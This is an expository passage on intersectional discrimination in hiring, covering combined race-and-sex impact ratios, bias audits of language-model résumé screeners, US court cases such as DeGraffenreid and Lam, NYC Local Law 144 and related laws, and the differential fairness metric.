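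Multiplying the ratios for race and sex can also overstate a disparity. Suppose an employer selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, whatever their sex, and that 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are Black. The ratio for race is 0.6. The ratio for sex is 34/46, or 0.74, even though sex makes no difference within either race. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.44, but the lowest ratio for any combination of race and sex is 0.6.

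Even when the combined ratio equals the product of the ratios for each attribute, an employer can pass the four-fifths rule on every attribute and fail it on the combination. Two ratios of 0.8 multiply to 0.64, and three multiply to about 0.51. To guarantee a combined ratio of 0.8, the employer would need a ratio of about 0.89 on each of two attributes, or about 0.93 on each of three.

Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that their conditions are "almost never randomly satisfied". The full theorem covers rejections as well as selections, so it requires independence among rejected applicants too. For a yes-or-no decision and two attributes with two values each, these conditions can all hold only if at least one attribute makes no difference to the selection rate.

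For the general case they prove an upper bound. Pick an outcome at random, in proportion to how common it is, then pick two people at random from those who received it, and compare their groups' rates for that outcome. For all but a share δ of such comparisons,

gap ≤ (sum of the single-attribute gaps) + 2√2 × s / √δ

where s measures how far the data depart from independence and is zero when the conditions hold. In the running example s is about 0.06. With δ at 10%, the bound guarantees only that nine comparisons in ten have a ratio of at least 0.40, when in fact none is below 0.68.

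Molina and Loiseau's experiments had a similar result. They trained a program to predict poverty from 1990 US census data on about 2.5 million people and tested it on various sets of eight attributes. The sum of the single-attribute gaps was reasonably close to the true worst gap on average, but the bound was far above it. The estimates improved when they merged closely related attributes wherever there was enough data, such as by treating sex and race as one attribute with four values. An auditor who has only single-attribute figures can therefore make a reasonable guess at the worst gap, but cannot rule out a serious disparity.

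### What tests of software have found

The best-known measurement of a combined group comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that classify the gender of a face in a photograph. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the programs were more accurate for men than for women, but accuracy fell most for darker-skinned women, whom they misclassified about 30% of the time. That figure applies only to products from 2018. The study matters here mainly because it led researchers to report error rates for combinations of skin colour and gender.

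Most of the evidence on hiring comes from experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Researchers give a model résumés with the same or randomly assigned qualifications and change the names to suggest a different sex or race. Any consistent difference in how the model treats the résumés is then a response to the name. These experiments show whether single-attribute results can mislead about a particular model. Because real applicants also differ in experience, education and writing style, the experiments cannot show how often employers' own systems pass on each attribute but fail on a combination.

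Testing race alone can miss a disparity when race affects men and women in opposite ways. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference between Black and white candidates was only 0.07 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. But compared with white men, Black men scored 0.30 points lower, white women 0.22 higher and Black women 0.38 higher. Being Black lowered a man's score and raised a woman's, and because the two effects nearly cancelled, an audit of race alone would have found almost no disparity.

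The interaction here favours Black women. Adding the separate effects of being a woman and being Black would put them slightly below white men, but they came out highest of the four groups. Black men came out lowest.

The differences are small. If an employer had advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would have passed. Black women's chances would have been 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. If the groups were of equal size, Black men's pass rate would have been about 91% of Black women's, well above four-fifths. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary of the version published in *PNAS Nexus*, extends the results to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

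Black men also fared worst in an experiment with a different kind of model. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used three models that convert text into lists of numbers, so that a computer can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They put 120 first names on more than 500 real résumés, took the 10% that best matched each job, and tested whether one group appeared significantly more often among them. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each combination of the three models and nine occupations.

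| Groups compared | Tests favouring the first | Tests favouring the second | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| White men and white women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| Black men and Black women | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Black men lost most of the tests against Black women and every test against white men, even though the top row suggests that women need protection. (The rows need not add up, since each comparison takes the top 10% of a different pool.) When Wilson and Caliskan compared race alone, white names did better in about 85% of tests, much closer to the result for men than for women.

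These counts of significant differences don't measure how large the gaps were. Wilson and Caliskan also didn't compare groups that differ in both attributes, such as Black women and white men. The racial result depended partly on how common the names were. To reflect the US population, they had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text. With equally common names, the models favoured Black candidates in 14 of the 27 race tests and white candidates in six. Rare names may therefore explain much of the original result, but applicants who have them would still be at a disadvantage.

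Black women fare worst in some experiments. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit of the advice models give about named people, in which Black women received the least favourable results across 42 prompt templates. It also cites an experiment with more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, in which the models favoured names typical of white women.

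### Newer models and conflicting results

The largest recent comparison of models suggests the direction of bias has changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to call candidates for a phone interview, using about 6,000 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in having a typically Black or typically white name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, said yes to white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points, and the other two showed no significant gap.

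Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations of race and gender, but they report the race gap and the gender gap separately. One of the newest models, GPT-5.4-mini, has no significant gap on either. It may treat all four groups alike, or opposite effects may cancel out, as they nearly did for race in the experiment by An and colleagues. We can't tell which from the two average gaps alone.

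The results for GPT-3.5 also conflict. It favoured women when An and colleagues asked for a score out of 100, and men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. It favoured men again when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked it to estimate salaries. A model's bias may change from one task to another, so an audit of its scores may not predict whom it would choose to interview.

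Keita and colleagues gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. This held within all six groups, so a test of gender alone would have given the right direction for everyone. However, the versions differed in descriptive words as well as names, with words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, when the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

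*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test for an interaction between race and gender, but of job advertisements rather than applicants. Six models played job seekers of different races and genders and rated their interest in adverts from 1 to 10. When the adverts contained subtly exclusionary language, the models' ratings averaged 6.80 as Black women and 6.78 as Black men, the lowest of any group. Race affected the ratings, gender hardly did, and there was no significant interaction, so testing race alone would have been enough to find this disparity.

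Other experiments find no significant effect. Vohra and Ravikiran published their plan in advance, then tested models on hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as changing the names. Evidence from India is also mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites one study in which models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, and another in which changing the names in interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect.

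## How anti-discrimination law treats combined groups

A low selection rate for Black women helps a plaintiff only if the court will consider Black women as a group. In 1976 a federal judge in St. Louis refused to do so, and much of the later law responds to his ruling.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Before 1970, General Motors employed one Black woman at its St. Louis assembly plant, as a janitor. It kept women off most of the assembly line, citing Missouri laws that limited their working hours. It employed some women in the "cushion room", where workers made car seats and upholstery, but none were Black. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), GM began to disregard the state laws in May 1970. It hired six Black women for production work that year, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

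In January 1974, during a recession, GM cut the plant's workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union agreement required it to lay off the newest workers first, which meant everyone hired after 24 May 1968. The layoffs included every Black woman at the plant except the janitor.

Five of the women sued GM and the union on behalf of Black women at the plant. They argued that the layoff rule continued the effects of past discrimination. GM had not hired Black women for production jobs in earlier years, so none of them could have built up enough seniority to keep their jobs.

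In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that the Black women suing General Motors (GM) could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". He had first refused to decide the case without a trial, then reconsidered on his own initiative. He rejected the sex claim partly because GM had hired women before Title VII existed, though those women were white. He thought the race claim belonged with another race suit against GM. When the judge in that suit refused to combine the two cases, Wangelin dismissed the women's case entirely.

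He gave two reasons for refusing a combined claim. Allowing one would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended, and it would open a Pandora's box of new protected classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Crenshaw (1989) quotes the second reason at length in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*.

The judge was right that combinations multiply quickly, but a court hearing a lawsuit only has to examine the plaintiffs' group. The number of combinations is a much bigger problem for an auditor who has to check them all in advance.

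The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose rulings bind the trial courts in its region, wrote that it did "not subscribe entirely" to Wangelin's reasoning. It did not adopt his view that Black women cannot bring a combined claim. It upheld part of his decision on a different ground, two recent Supreme Court rulings that protected seniority systems, and sent the rest of the case back.

### Crenshaw's argument

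Crenshaw's reply to rulings like Wangelin's can be set out in five steps:

1. Courts treat race discrimination and sex discrimination as separate wrongs, and expect a plaintiff to prove one or the other.
2. They take their idea of each wrong from people who have only that disadvantage. White women's experience defines sex discrimination, and Black men's experience defines race discrimination.
3. Black women may suffer the same discrimination as white women, the same discrimination as Black men, both at once, or discrimination directed at Black women in particular.
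4. The law therefore protects Black women only to the extent that their experience matches that of white women or Black men.
5. Adding Black women to the existing categories would leave this standard in place, so the framework itself has to change.

*DeGraffenreid* supports the second step, because the judge treated GM's record with white women as its record with women in general. Crenshaw finds further support in suits by white men who claim an employer favoured others over them. If such a man had to prove race and sex discrimination separately, the employer could answer the first claim by pointing to its treatment of white women and the second by pointing to its treatment of Black men. Crenshaw found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim on this ground, so judges apparently treated a claim as combining race and sex only when the plaintiff was a Black woman.

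Her second case, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), was a disparate-impact claim. Moore, a Black woman, alleged that the company discriminated in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held 70% to 77% of first-level supervisory jobs, white women held 2% to 3%, and Black women held 0% to 2%. The courts would not let Moore represent all women because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman and they doubted she could adequately represent white women.

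That left Moore with statistics on Black women alone. The court counted only Black women qualified for the jobs, and found that she had not shown there were any. It added that even if Black women's share of supervisory jobs should match their share of employees, promoting two of them would have been enough to reach that share. It was unwilling to find a disparate impact based on such small numbers.

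The plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* lost because the judge would consider only discrimination against women as a whole or Black people as a whole, while Moore lost because the judges limited her case to Black women.

In a third case, *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical plant for race discrimination on behalf of all its Black employees. The trial court allowed them to represent only Black women. It found extensive race discrimination and awarded the women back pay and seniority, but gave Black men nothing, and the appeals court agreed.

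Crenshaw criticizes the court in *DeGraffenreid* for ignoring how Black women differ from white women, and the court in *Moore* for making too much of the difference. She anticipates the objection that these criticisms are inconsistent, and replies with an analogy to a crossroads. A car may hit someone standing there from any direction, or several cars may hit her at once, and it can be impossible to tell afterwards which driver was responsible. Similarly, a Black woman may be harmed by sex discrimination, race discrimination or both together, so a court should not assume that her claim always takes the same form.

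This answers the charge of contradiction, but three cases are too few to show how often courts made these mistakes. Crenshaw acknowledges that some courts had already held that Title VII protects Black women from combined discrimination. The résumé experiments in which Black men fared worst suggest that her third step applies to other combined groups. Judges have mostly not taken her fifth and most ambitious step. Those who accept combined claims have usually treated Black women as a subgroup within the existing categories.

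### Jefferies, Lam and Frappied

The Fifth Circuit became the first appeals court to accept a combined claim in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), nine years before Crenshaw's essay. Jefferies, a Black woman, had worked for a Texas non-profit since 1967 and had repeatedly applied for promotion. Each position she sought had gone to a man or a non-Black woman. In 1974 she applied to be a field representative and learned that a Black man already held the job on an acting basis.

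The trial judge found no race discrimination, because the man was Black, and no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory positions. The appeals court upheld the finding on race but sent the sex claim back for more findings. It also held that the judge should have considered a separate claim of discrimination against Black women, and gave three reasons.

The court's first reason was the wording of Title VII, which forbids discrimination because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The court read "or" to mean any or all of these. It added that the House of Representatives had rejected an amendment to insert "solely" before "sex".

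The Fifth Circuit's second argument came from "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer disadvantages only those women who have some further characteristic. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the Supreme Court had ruled against a company that refused to hire women with preschool-age children but hired men who had them. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that it would be absurd to protect mothers of young children in this way but not Black women, since race is itself a protected attribute.

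The court's third reason was that Black women would have no remedy for discrimination against them alone if an employer could defend itself by pointing to its treatment of Black men and white women. The court therefore held that both groups fall outside a Black woman's protected class, so evidence that the employer treated those groups well could not defeat her claim.

Judge Randall, who wrote the court's opinion, disagreed with this part in a footnote. She pointed out that the additional characteristic in the sex-plus cases was not a protected attribute, so those cases did not establish how to handle evidence about white women and Black men when a claim involves both race and sex. She would have sent the question back to the trial judge. Her objection weakens the second reason but does not affect the third.

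The Ninth Circuit drew directly on Crenshaw in *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994). Maivan Lam, who was born in Vietnam to French and Vietnamese parents, applied to direct the law school's Pacific Asian legal studies programme and made the shortlist of ten from around 100 applicants. A professor she had clashed with then became chair of the committee and called her a poor scholar who was unfit to teach anywhere at the university. The faculty eventually cancelled the search.

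The trial judge dismissed Lam's claim about this search because the law school had favourably considered an Asian man and a white woman. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision, saying that a court must ask "whether the employer discriminates on the basis of that combination of factors" (quoted in *Lam's Legacy*, a *California Law Review* note). It explained that Asian women face stereotypes that Asian men and white women do not, so an employer may discriminate against them while treating both other groups well. The court still upheld the ruling for the university on a second search, in which Lam had also applied.

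Under *Lam*, an employer cannot refute a Black woman's combined claim by showing that it treats Black men fairly, but she may support her claim by showing that it treats them badly. This avoids part of the problem in *Moore*, since a plaintiff can claim discrimination against a combined group and still use evidence about the larger groups.

The next extension combined attributes protected by different statutes. In the Tenth Circuit's *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, LLC* (2020), a company bought a Colorado casino and then laid off many employees in January 2013 while advertising 59 open positions. Eight women and one man, all aged forty or older, sued. The women claimed disparate treatment of, and disparate impact on, women over forty. The company argued that age claims belonged under the separate age discrimination statute.

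The court became the first federal appeals court to hold that Title VII covers such "sex-plus-age" claims. It relied on the Supreme Court's holding in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that an employer violates Title VII if it would have decided differently had the employee been of another sex. An employer that dismisses older women but keeps comparable older men therefore discriminates by sex, even if it also keeps younger women. The court also cited a field experiment with 40,000 job applications that found stronger evidence of age discrimination against women than against men.

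The Tenth Circuit revived the women's disparate-impact claim under Title VII but upheld the dismissal of their disparate-treatment claim. The trial judge had rejected the impact claim only because he thought the law did not allow sex-plus-age claims, and the company raised no other objection on appeal. The court therefore did not have to decide what statistics would prove a disparate impact on older women. Its reasoning gives little guidance on that question, because *Bostock* concerns how an employer treats an individual, while disparate impact requires a comparison between groups.

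### What the courts have not settled

The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether Title VII allows combined claims, according to *Lam's Legacy*. The Fifth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits allow claims that combine race and sex, and the Sixth Circuit joined them in *Shazor v. Professional Transit Management* (2014). *Lam's Legacy* counts the Eighth Circuit as rejecting such claims because of *DeGraffenreid*, but this overstates the disagreement, since the appeals judges distanced themselves from District Judge Wangelin's reasoning and decided the case on another ground. The Tenth Circuit noted that the Second and Sixth Circuits had left open the question of claims that combine sex and age.

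Even within the Ninth Circuit, trial courts have applied *Lam* inconsistently. Some have allowed claims that combine national origin with religion, or race with age. Others still separate a plaintiff's claims, especially when the attributes fall under different statutes. In *White v. Disbrow*, a court allowed a Black man to proceed with a claim that his employer's practices had a disparate impact on Black men, even though the employer had given a white man the job. Most leading cases concern disparate treatment, so there is little case law on measuring disparate impact on a combined group.

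The right comparison group for Black women is unresolved. A sex-plus claim compares women and men who share the additional characteristic. *Frappied* compared older women with older men, so by the same logic a court would compare Black women with Black men. A court could also compare them with white women, or with the group that has the highest selection rate. The choice can change the result under the four-fifths rule, as the running example and the earlier additive example show.

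| Comparison | Running example | Additive example |
|---|---|---|
| All women with all men | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| All Black applicants with all white applicants | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Black women with Black men | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Black women with white women | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Black women with white men | 0.68 | 0.68 |

In the additive example, where being a woman and being Black each lower the selection rate by eight points, the employer passes every comparison except the one between Black women and white men. Comparing Black women with white women measures only the disadvantage of being Black, and comparing them with Black men measures only the disadvantage of being a woman. If courts limited Black women to those two comparisons, they would recognise discrimination particular to Black women more readily than two ordinary disadvantages that add up.

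Plaintiffs who bring combined claims also seem to lose more often. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015) quotes a 2011 study in which these plaintiffs were half as likely to win as other plaintiffs. It also quotes Kotkin's 2009 study of summary judgments (rulings without a trial), in which employers won 96% of cases with multiple claims, compared with 73% of employment discrimination cases in general.

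*Lam's Legacy* repeats the 96% figure as the share of intersectional cases that workers lose. But Kotkin's sample consisted of summary judgments, and a plaintiff may allege both race and age discrimination without claiming that the two interacted. Some plaintiffs may also list several grounds because they have little evidence for any of them. The lower success rate is consistent with courts handling combined claims badly, but doesn't prove it.

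### What the Uniform Guidelines require employers to compare

The agencies that wrote the Uniform Guidelines considered combined groups in the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). Question 17 is whether employers should compare men with women and, separately, Black applicants with white applicants, or compare white men, white women, Black men and Black women as four groups.

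The agencies chose separate comparisons by sex and by race. They reasoned that a neutral procedure that passes both probably does not disadvantage a group defined by both either. They concluded that "there is no obligation to make comparisons for subgroups", but added that employers must keep records and that "any apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest the presence of discrimination".

The agencies offered no evidence that adverse impact on a combined group was unlikely. Their reasoning is more plausible if "free of adverse impact" means equal selection rates, because a disparity between combined groups could then arise only if race had opposite effects on men and women. But the four-fifths rule permits some inequality, so an employer can pass it on each attribute and still have a ratio of 0.64 or lower between the selection rates of two combined groups.

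The final warning would cover a plant like GM's before 1970, which had almost no Black women. It is less clear that the warning would cover an employer that selects 34% of Black women and 50% of white men, because that employer does not exclude any group entirely.

The EEOC has been more receptive to combined claims in other contexts. Its compliance manual, as the Tenth Circuit quoted it in 2020, recognised discrimination based on two or more protected classes, even when they fall under different statutes. The commission also filed a brief supporting the women in *Frappied*. Black women could therefore still sue an employer that followed the 1979 answer and never calculated a selection rate for them.

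Under the 1979 document, employers need to make annual adverse-impact determinations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. For hiring, they should also check groups that make up more than 2% of applicants.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires the calculation for combined groups that the federal agencies made optional. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires yearly independent bias audits of hiring and promotion tools. Employers must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool. The federal retreat from disparate impact does not affect Local Law 144, because it is a city law.

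The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The ratios use selection rates if the tool selects people and scoring rates (the share of each group scoring above the median) if it scores them. Suppose a tool scores the 400 applicants in the running example, and 55 white men, 52 white women, 52 Black men and 41 Black women score above the median. The ratio for Black women is 41/55, or 0.75. The ratio for women overall is 93/107, or 0.87, as is the ratio for Black applicants overall. The city's rule requires the auditor to report all three figures.

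An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The city's illustration includes 17 Native American or Alaska Native women among 2,571 people, or 0.7%, so an auditor could exclude them. The summary must still include the number of people in an excluded category, their selection or scoring rate, and the reason for excluding them. The usual reason for such a limit is that ratios for very small groups are unreliable. But because the city applies the 2% limit to combined groups, an auditor can exclude the women of a racial group even when the group as a whole is large enough to include.

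Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool produces a ratio of 0.68 for Black women may keep using the tool if the employer publishes the result and gives the required notices, though it could still be liable under other discrimination laws. Under Local Law 144, the city can fine employers only for failing to follow the audit and notice requirements, up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

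Few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other employers may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city defines this narrowly, as covering tools whose output an employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other factor, or uses to override other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice violates the law.

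The published ratios may not describe an employer's own applicants. An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool if the employer contributed data or had not used the tool before. If one employer selects few Black women and the others select many, the pooled ratio can hide the difference.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Staff at the city's 311 helpline failed to route three-quarters of the auditors' test calls correctly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

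If an employer never posts a notice, an applicant may not know that software screened her, so she has little reason to complain. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find the employers that ignore the law.

### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

California's Senate Bill 1137, which took effect on 1 January 2025, amended the state's main civil rights, education and employment discrimination statutes so that protected characteristics include any combination of them. Legislators presented it as consistent with *Lam*. Under the amended statutes, a Black woman suing a California employer doesn't need to persuade a judge to follow *Jefferies* over *DeGraffenreid*. But the law doesn't require employers to calculate anything, and it leaves open which groups a court should compare.

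Other states rely on their courts. The National Women's Law Center filed a brief in a Maryland case, *Cheung v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, on how to interpret state and county discrimination law. In March 2026 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the plaintiff's race, sex and national-origin claims, but its opinion does not bind later cases.

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex together with another ground that EU law protects, such as ethnic origin, disability or age. Authorities may treat it as an aggravating factor when setting penalties. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law.

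The directive's reporting rules are narrower than its definition. Employers report pay gaps between women and men. If a gap of 5% or more in any category of workers has no objective justification and the employer doesn't correct it within six months, the employer must investigate it with workers' representatives. But the directive expressly does not require employers to collect data on grounds other than sex, so a company can comply with the reporting rules without learning whether it pays women from ethnic minorities less than other women.

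Section 14 of the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 covers combined discrimination, but it had not taken effect by the start of 2026. Ministers announced in 2011 that they would not bring it into force, to reduce the burden on business. In 2025 the Labour government asked for evidence on how to implement it. The leading case is still *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), in which the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal should have considered an Asian woman's claims of race and sex discrimination separately.

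Section 14 would allow a claim based on two characteristics, but no more, from a list of seven that includes age, disability, race and sex. The claimant would have to show that someone treated her less favourably than they would treat a person who shares neither characteristic. For a Black woman, that person could be a white man, which settles a question American courts have left open about whom to compare her with. But the section covers only direct discrimination, the British equivalent of disparate treatment, so an unexplained gap between Black women and white men in an employer's selection rates would not be enough on its own.

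## Differential fairness: the four-fifths ratio across all combinations

American courts have not settled whether to compare Black women with Black men, white women or white men. Differential fairness avoids this choice by comparing every combined group with every other and taking the largest ratio. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) introduced the metric in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* as an extension of the four-fifths rule.

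### The definition

A decision process is ε-differentially fair (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every outcome y and every pair of combined groups sᵢ and sⱼ,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(x) = y | sᵢ, θ) / P(M(x) = y | sⱼ, θ) ≤ e^ε

The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the decision process, such as a screening program.
- x is everything the process receives about one applicant, and M(x) is the outcome for that applicant.
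- sᵢ and sⱼ each give one value for every protected attribute, such as "Black, woman" and "white, man".
- θ describes the applicant pool: how common each kind of applicant is within each group. The condition must hold for every pool in a set of plausible ones, called Θ.
- e is the constant 2.718..., and ε is the number that limits how far apart the groups can be.

The decision process need not involve chance. Foulds and colleagues give the example of an employer that hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores in two groups of applicants each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 10 in one group and 12 in the other. About 31% of the first group and 93% of the second pass. These probabilities come from the spread of scores among the applicants, since the rule always gives the same result for the same score.

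An auditor who has records of only one applicant pool can use each group's actual rates as the probabilities. The smallest ε that satisfies the condition is then

ε = the largest value, over all outcomes, of ln(highest group rate / lowest group rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An ε of 0 means that every group has the same rate of every outcome. A ratio of 0.8 between the lowest and highest rates corresponds to ln(1/0.8), or about 0.223.

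| Lowest rate divided by highest | ε |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 0.68 | 0.386 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 |

### Rejections and other outcomes

Differential fairness applies the four-fifths rule's comparison to every outcome, not only selection. In the running example, white men and Black women are at the two extremes for both outcomes.

| Outcome | Highest rate | Lowest rate | Ratio | Logarithm |
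|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 50% (white men) | 34% (Black women) | 1.47 | 0.386 |
| Rejected | 66% (Black women) | 50% (white men) | 1.32 | 0.278 |

The employer's ε is the larger logarithm, 0.386. For sex alone or race alone, ε is ln(49/41), or 0.178, which is within the four-fifths limit of 0.223.

Counting rejections as well as selections changes ε a lot when nearly everyone passes. In the earlier background-check example, selections alone give an ε of 0.085, but women fail five times as often as men, so ε is ln(5), or 1.609. In the test-score example, one group passes about three times as often as the other, but the second group fails more than ten times as often as the first, so ε is 2.337.

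This sensitivity has a drawback. If 99.9% of one group and 99.7% of another pass a check, their failure rates are 0.1% and 0.3%, so ε is ln(3), or 1.10, the same as if one group were three times as likely to be hired. Whether a difference of two people in a thousand should score that high depends on the consequences of failing the check, which the formula leaves out.

The metric also handles decisions with more than two outcomes. Suppose an employer gives permanent jobs to 30% of white men and temporary jobs to 20%, but gives permanent jobs to 15% of Black women and temporary jobs to 35%. Half of each group gets a job, so the impact ratio is 1. But white men are twice as likely to get a permanent job, which makes ε at least 0.693.

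### Why the bound also covers single-attribute groups

A limit on the combined groups is automatically a limit on women compared with men, and on Black applicants compared with white applicants. The proof uses the same averaging that makes separate four-fifths checks redundant once the combinations pass. For any outcome, the rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for women of each race, so it cannot be above the highest rate for any combined group or below the lowest. The same is true of men and of every other group that leaves some attributes open. If H and L are the highest and lowest rates among combined groups, and H′ and L′ are the highest and lowest among the larger groups, then H′ ≤ H and L′ ≥ L. Therefore

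H′ / L′ ≤ H / L ≤ e^ε

This holds for each outcome separately, which completes the proof. With five two-valued attributes, an auditor who checks the 32 groups defined by all five therefore sets a limit for all 243 groups defined by any selection of those attributes.

The result holds even when the averages show the opposite pattern from the combined groups. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with an invented university admissions example that uses figures from a medical study of kidney-stone treatments.

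| | Gender A | Gender B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

Within each race, the university admits gender A more often, but overall it admits gender B more often, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The rejection rates give an ε of 0.233 for gender alone, 0.867 for race alone, and 1.511 for the combinations of gender and race.

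Foulds and colleagues also measured ε on two datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. COMPAS, named after a program that predicts reoffending, covers about 7,200 criminal defendants and records whether police arrested them again within two years. Adult contains 1994 US census records and shows who earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Attributes | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|
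| Race | 0.100 | 0.919 |
| Gender | 0.926 | 1.027 |
| Race and gender | 1.316 | 1.751 |
| Race, gender and nationality | – | 1.975 |

On COMPAS, race alone is well within the four-fifths limit, but adding race to gender raises ε from 0.926 to 1.316, which is more than the sum of the two separate values (1.026). On Adult, the combined value is less than the sum. Molina and Loiseau found that adding up single-attribute gaps is a reasonable guide on average, but these results show that it can underestimate or overestimate the combined value.

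### The link to differential privacy

The definition is modeled on differential privacy, a standard for publishing results calculated from personal data. A calculation is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. Someone who sees the result then learns little about whether a particular person's record was in the data.

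Foulds and colleagues replace the two databases with two combined groups. The "secret" is now the applicant's race and sex, and someone who sees only the outcome should learn little about it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of sᵢ against sⱼ after the outcome = odds before × P(y | sᵢ) / P(y | sⱼ)

and the definition keeps the last factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε. In the running example, an applicant is as likely to be a white man as a Black woman. After news of a selection, the odds that it was a white man are 50 to 34, or 1.47 to 1. After news of a rejection they are 50 to 66.

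This guarantee matters less in hiring than it might elsewhere, because an employer has usually seen the applicant's name and may have met her. In *Differential Fairness*, a longer treatment of the metric, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) assume that whoever uses the outcome follows it and sees nothing else about the person. They acknowledge that a judge who reads a risk score alongside a case file breaks this assumption. To measure the fairness of the judge and the program together, an auditor would have to calculate ε from the judge's final decisions.

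The second guarantee is that, if every outcome has a value of zero or more, the average value one group receives is at most e^ε times the average for any other group. For the employer with permanent and temporary jobs, suppose a permanent job is worth 3, a temporary job 1 and a rejection 0. White men then receive 1.1 on average and Black women 0.8, a ratio of 1.375, which is within the limit of 2. The guarantee does not hold if some outcomes have negative value, as a rejection might after weeks of unpaid interviews.

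### Disparities that were there before the decision

A program that learns from past decisions may copy a disparity, shrink it or enlarge it. Foulds and colleagues measure the change by subtracting the ε of the training data from the ε of the program, and call the difference bias amplification. Suppose the lowest ratio was 0.7 in an employer's past hiring and is 0.6 in a program trained on it. Then ε rises from 0.357 to 0.511, a bias amplification of 0.154. The ordinary programs they trained had a bias amplification of 0.266 on Adult and 0.233 on COMPAS.

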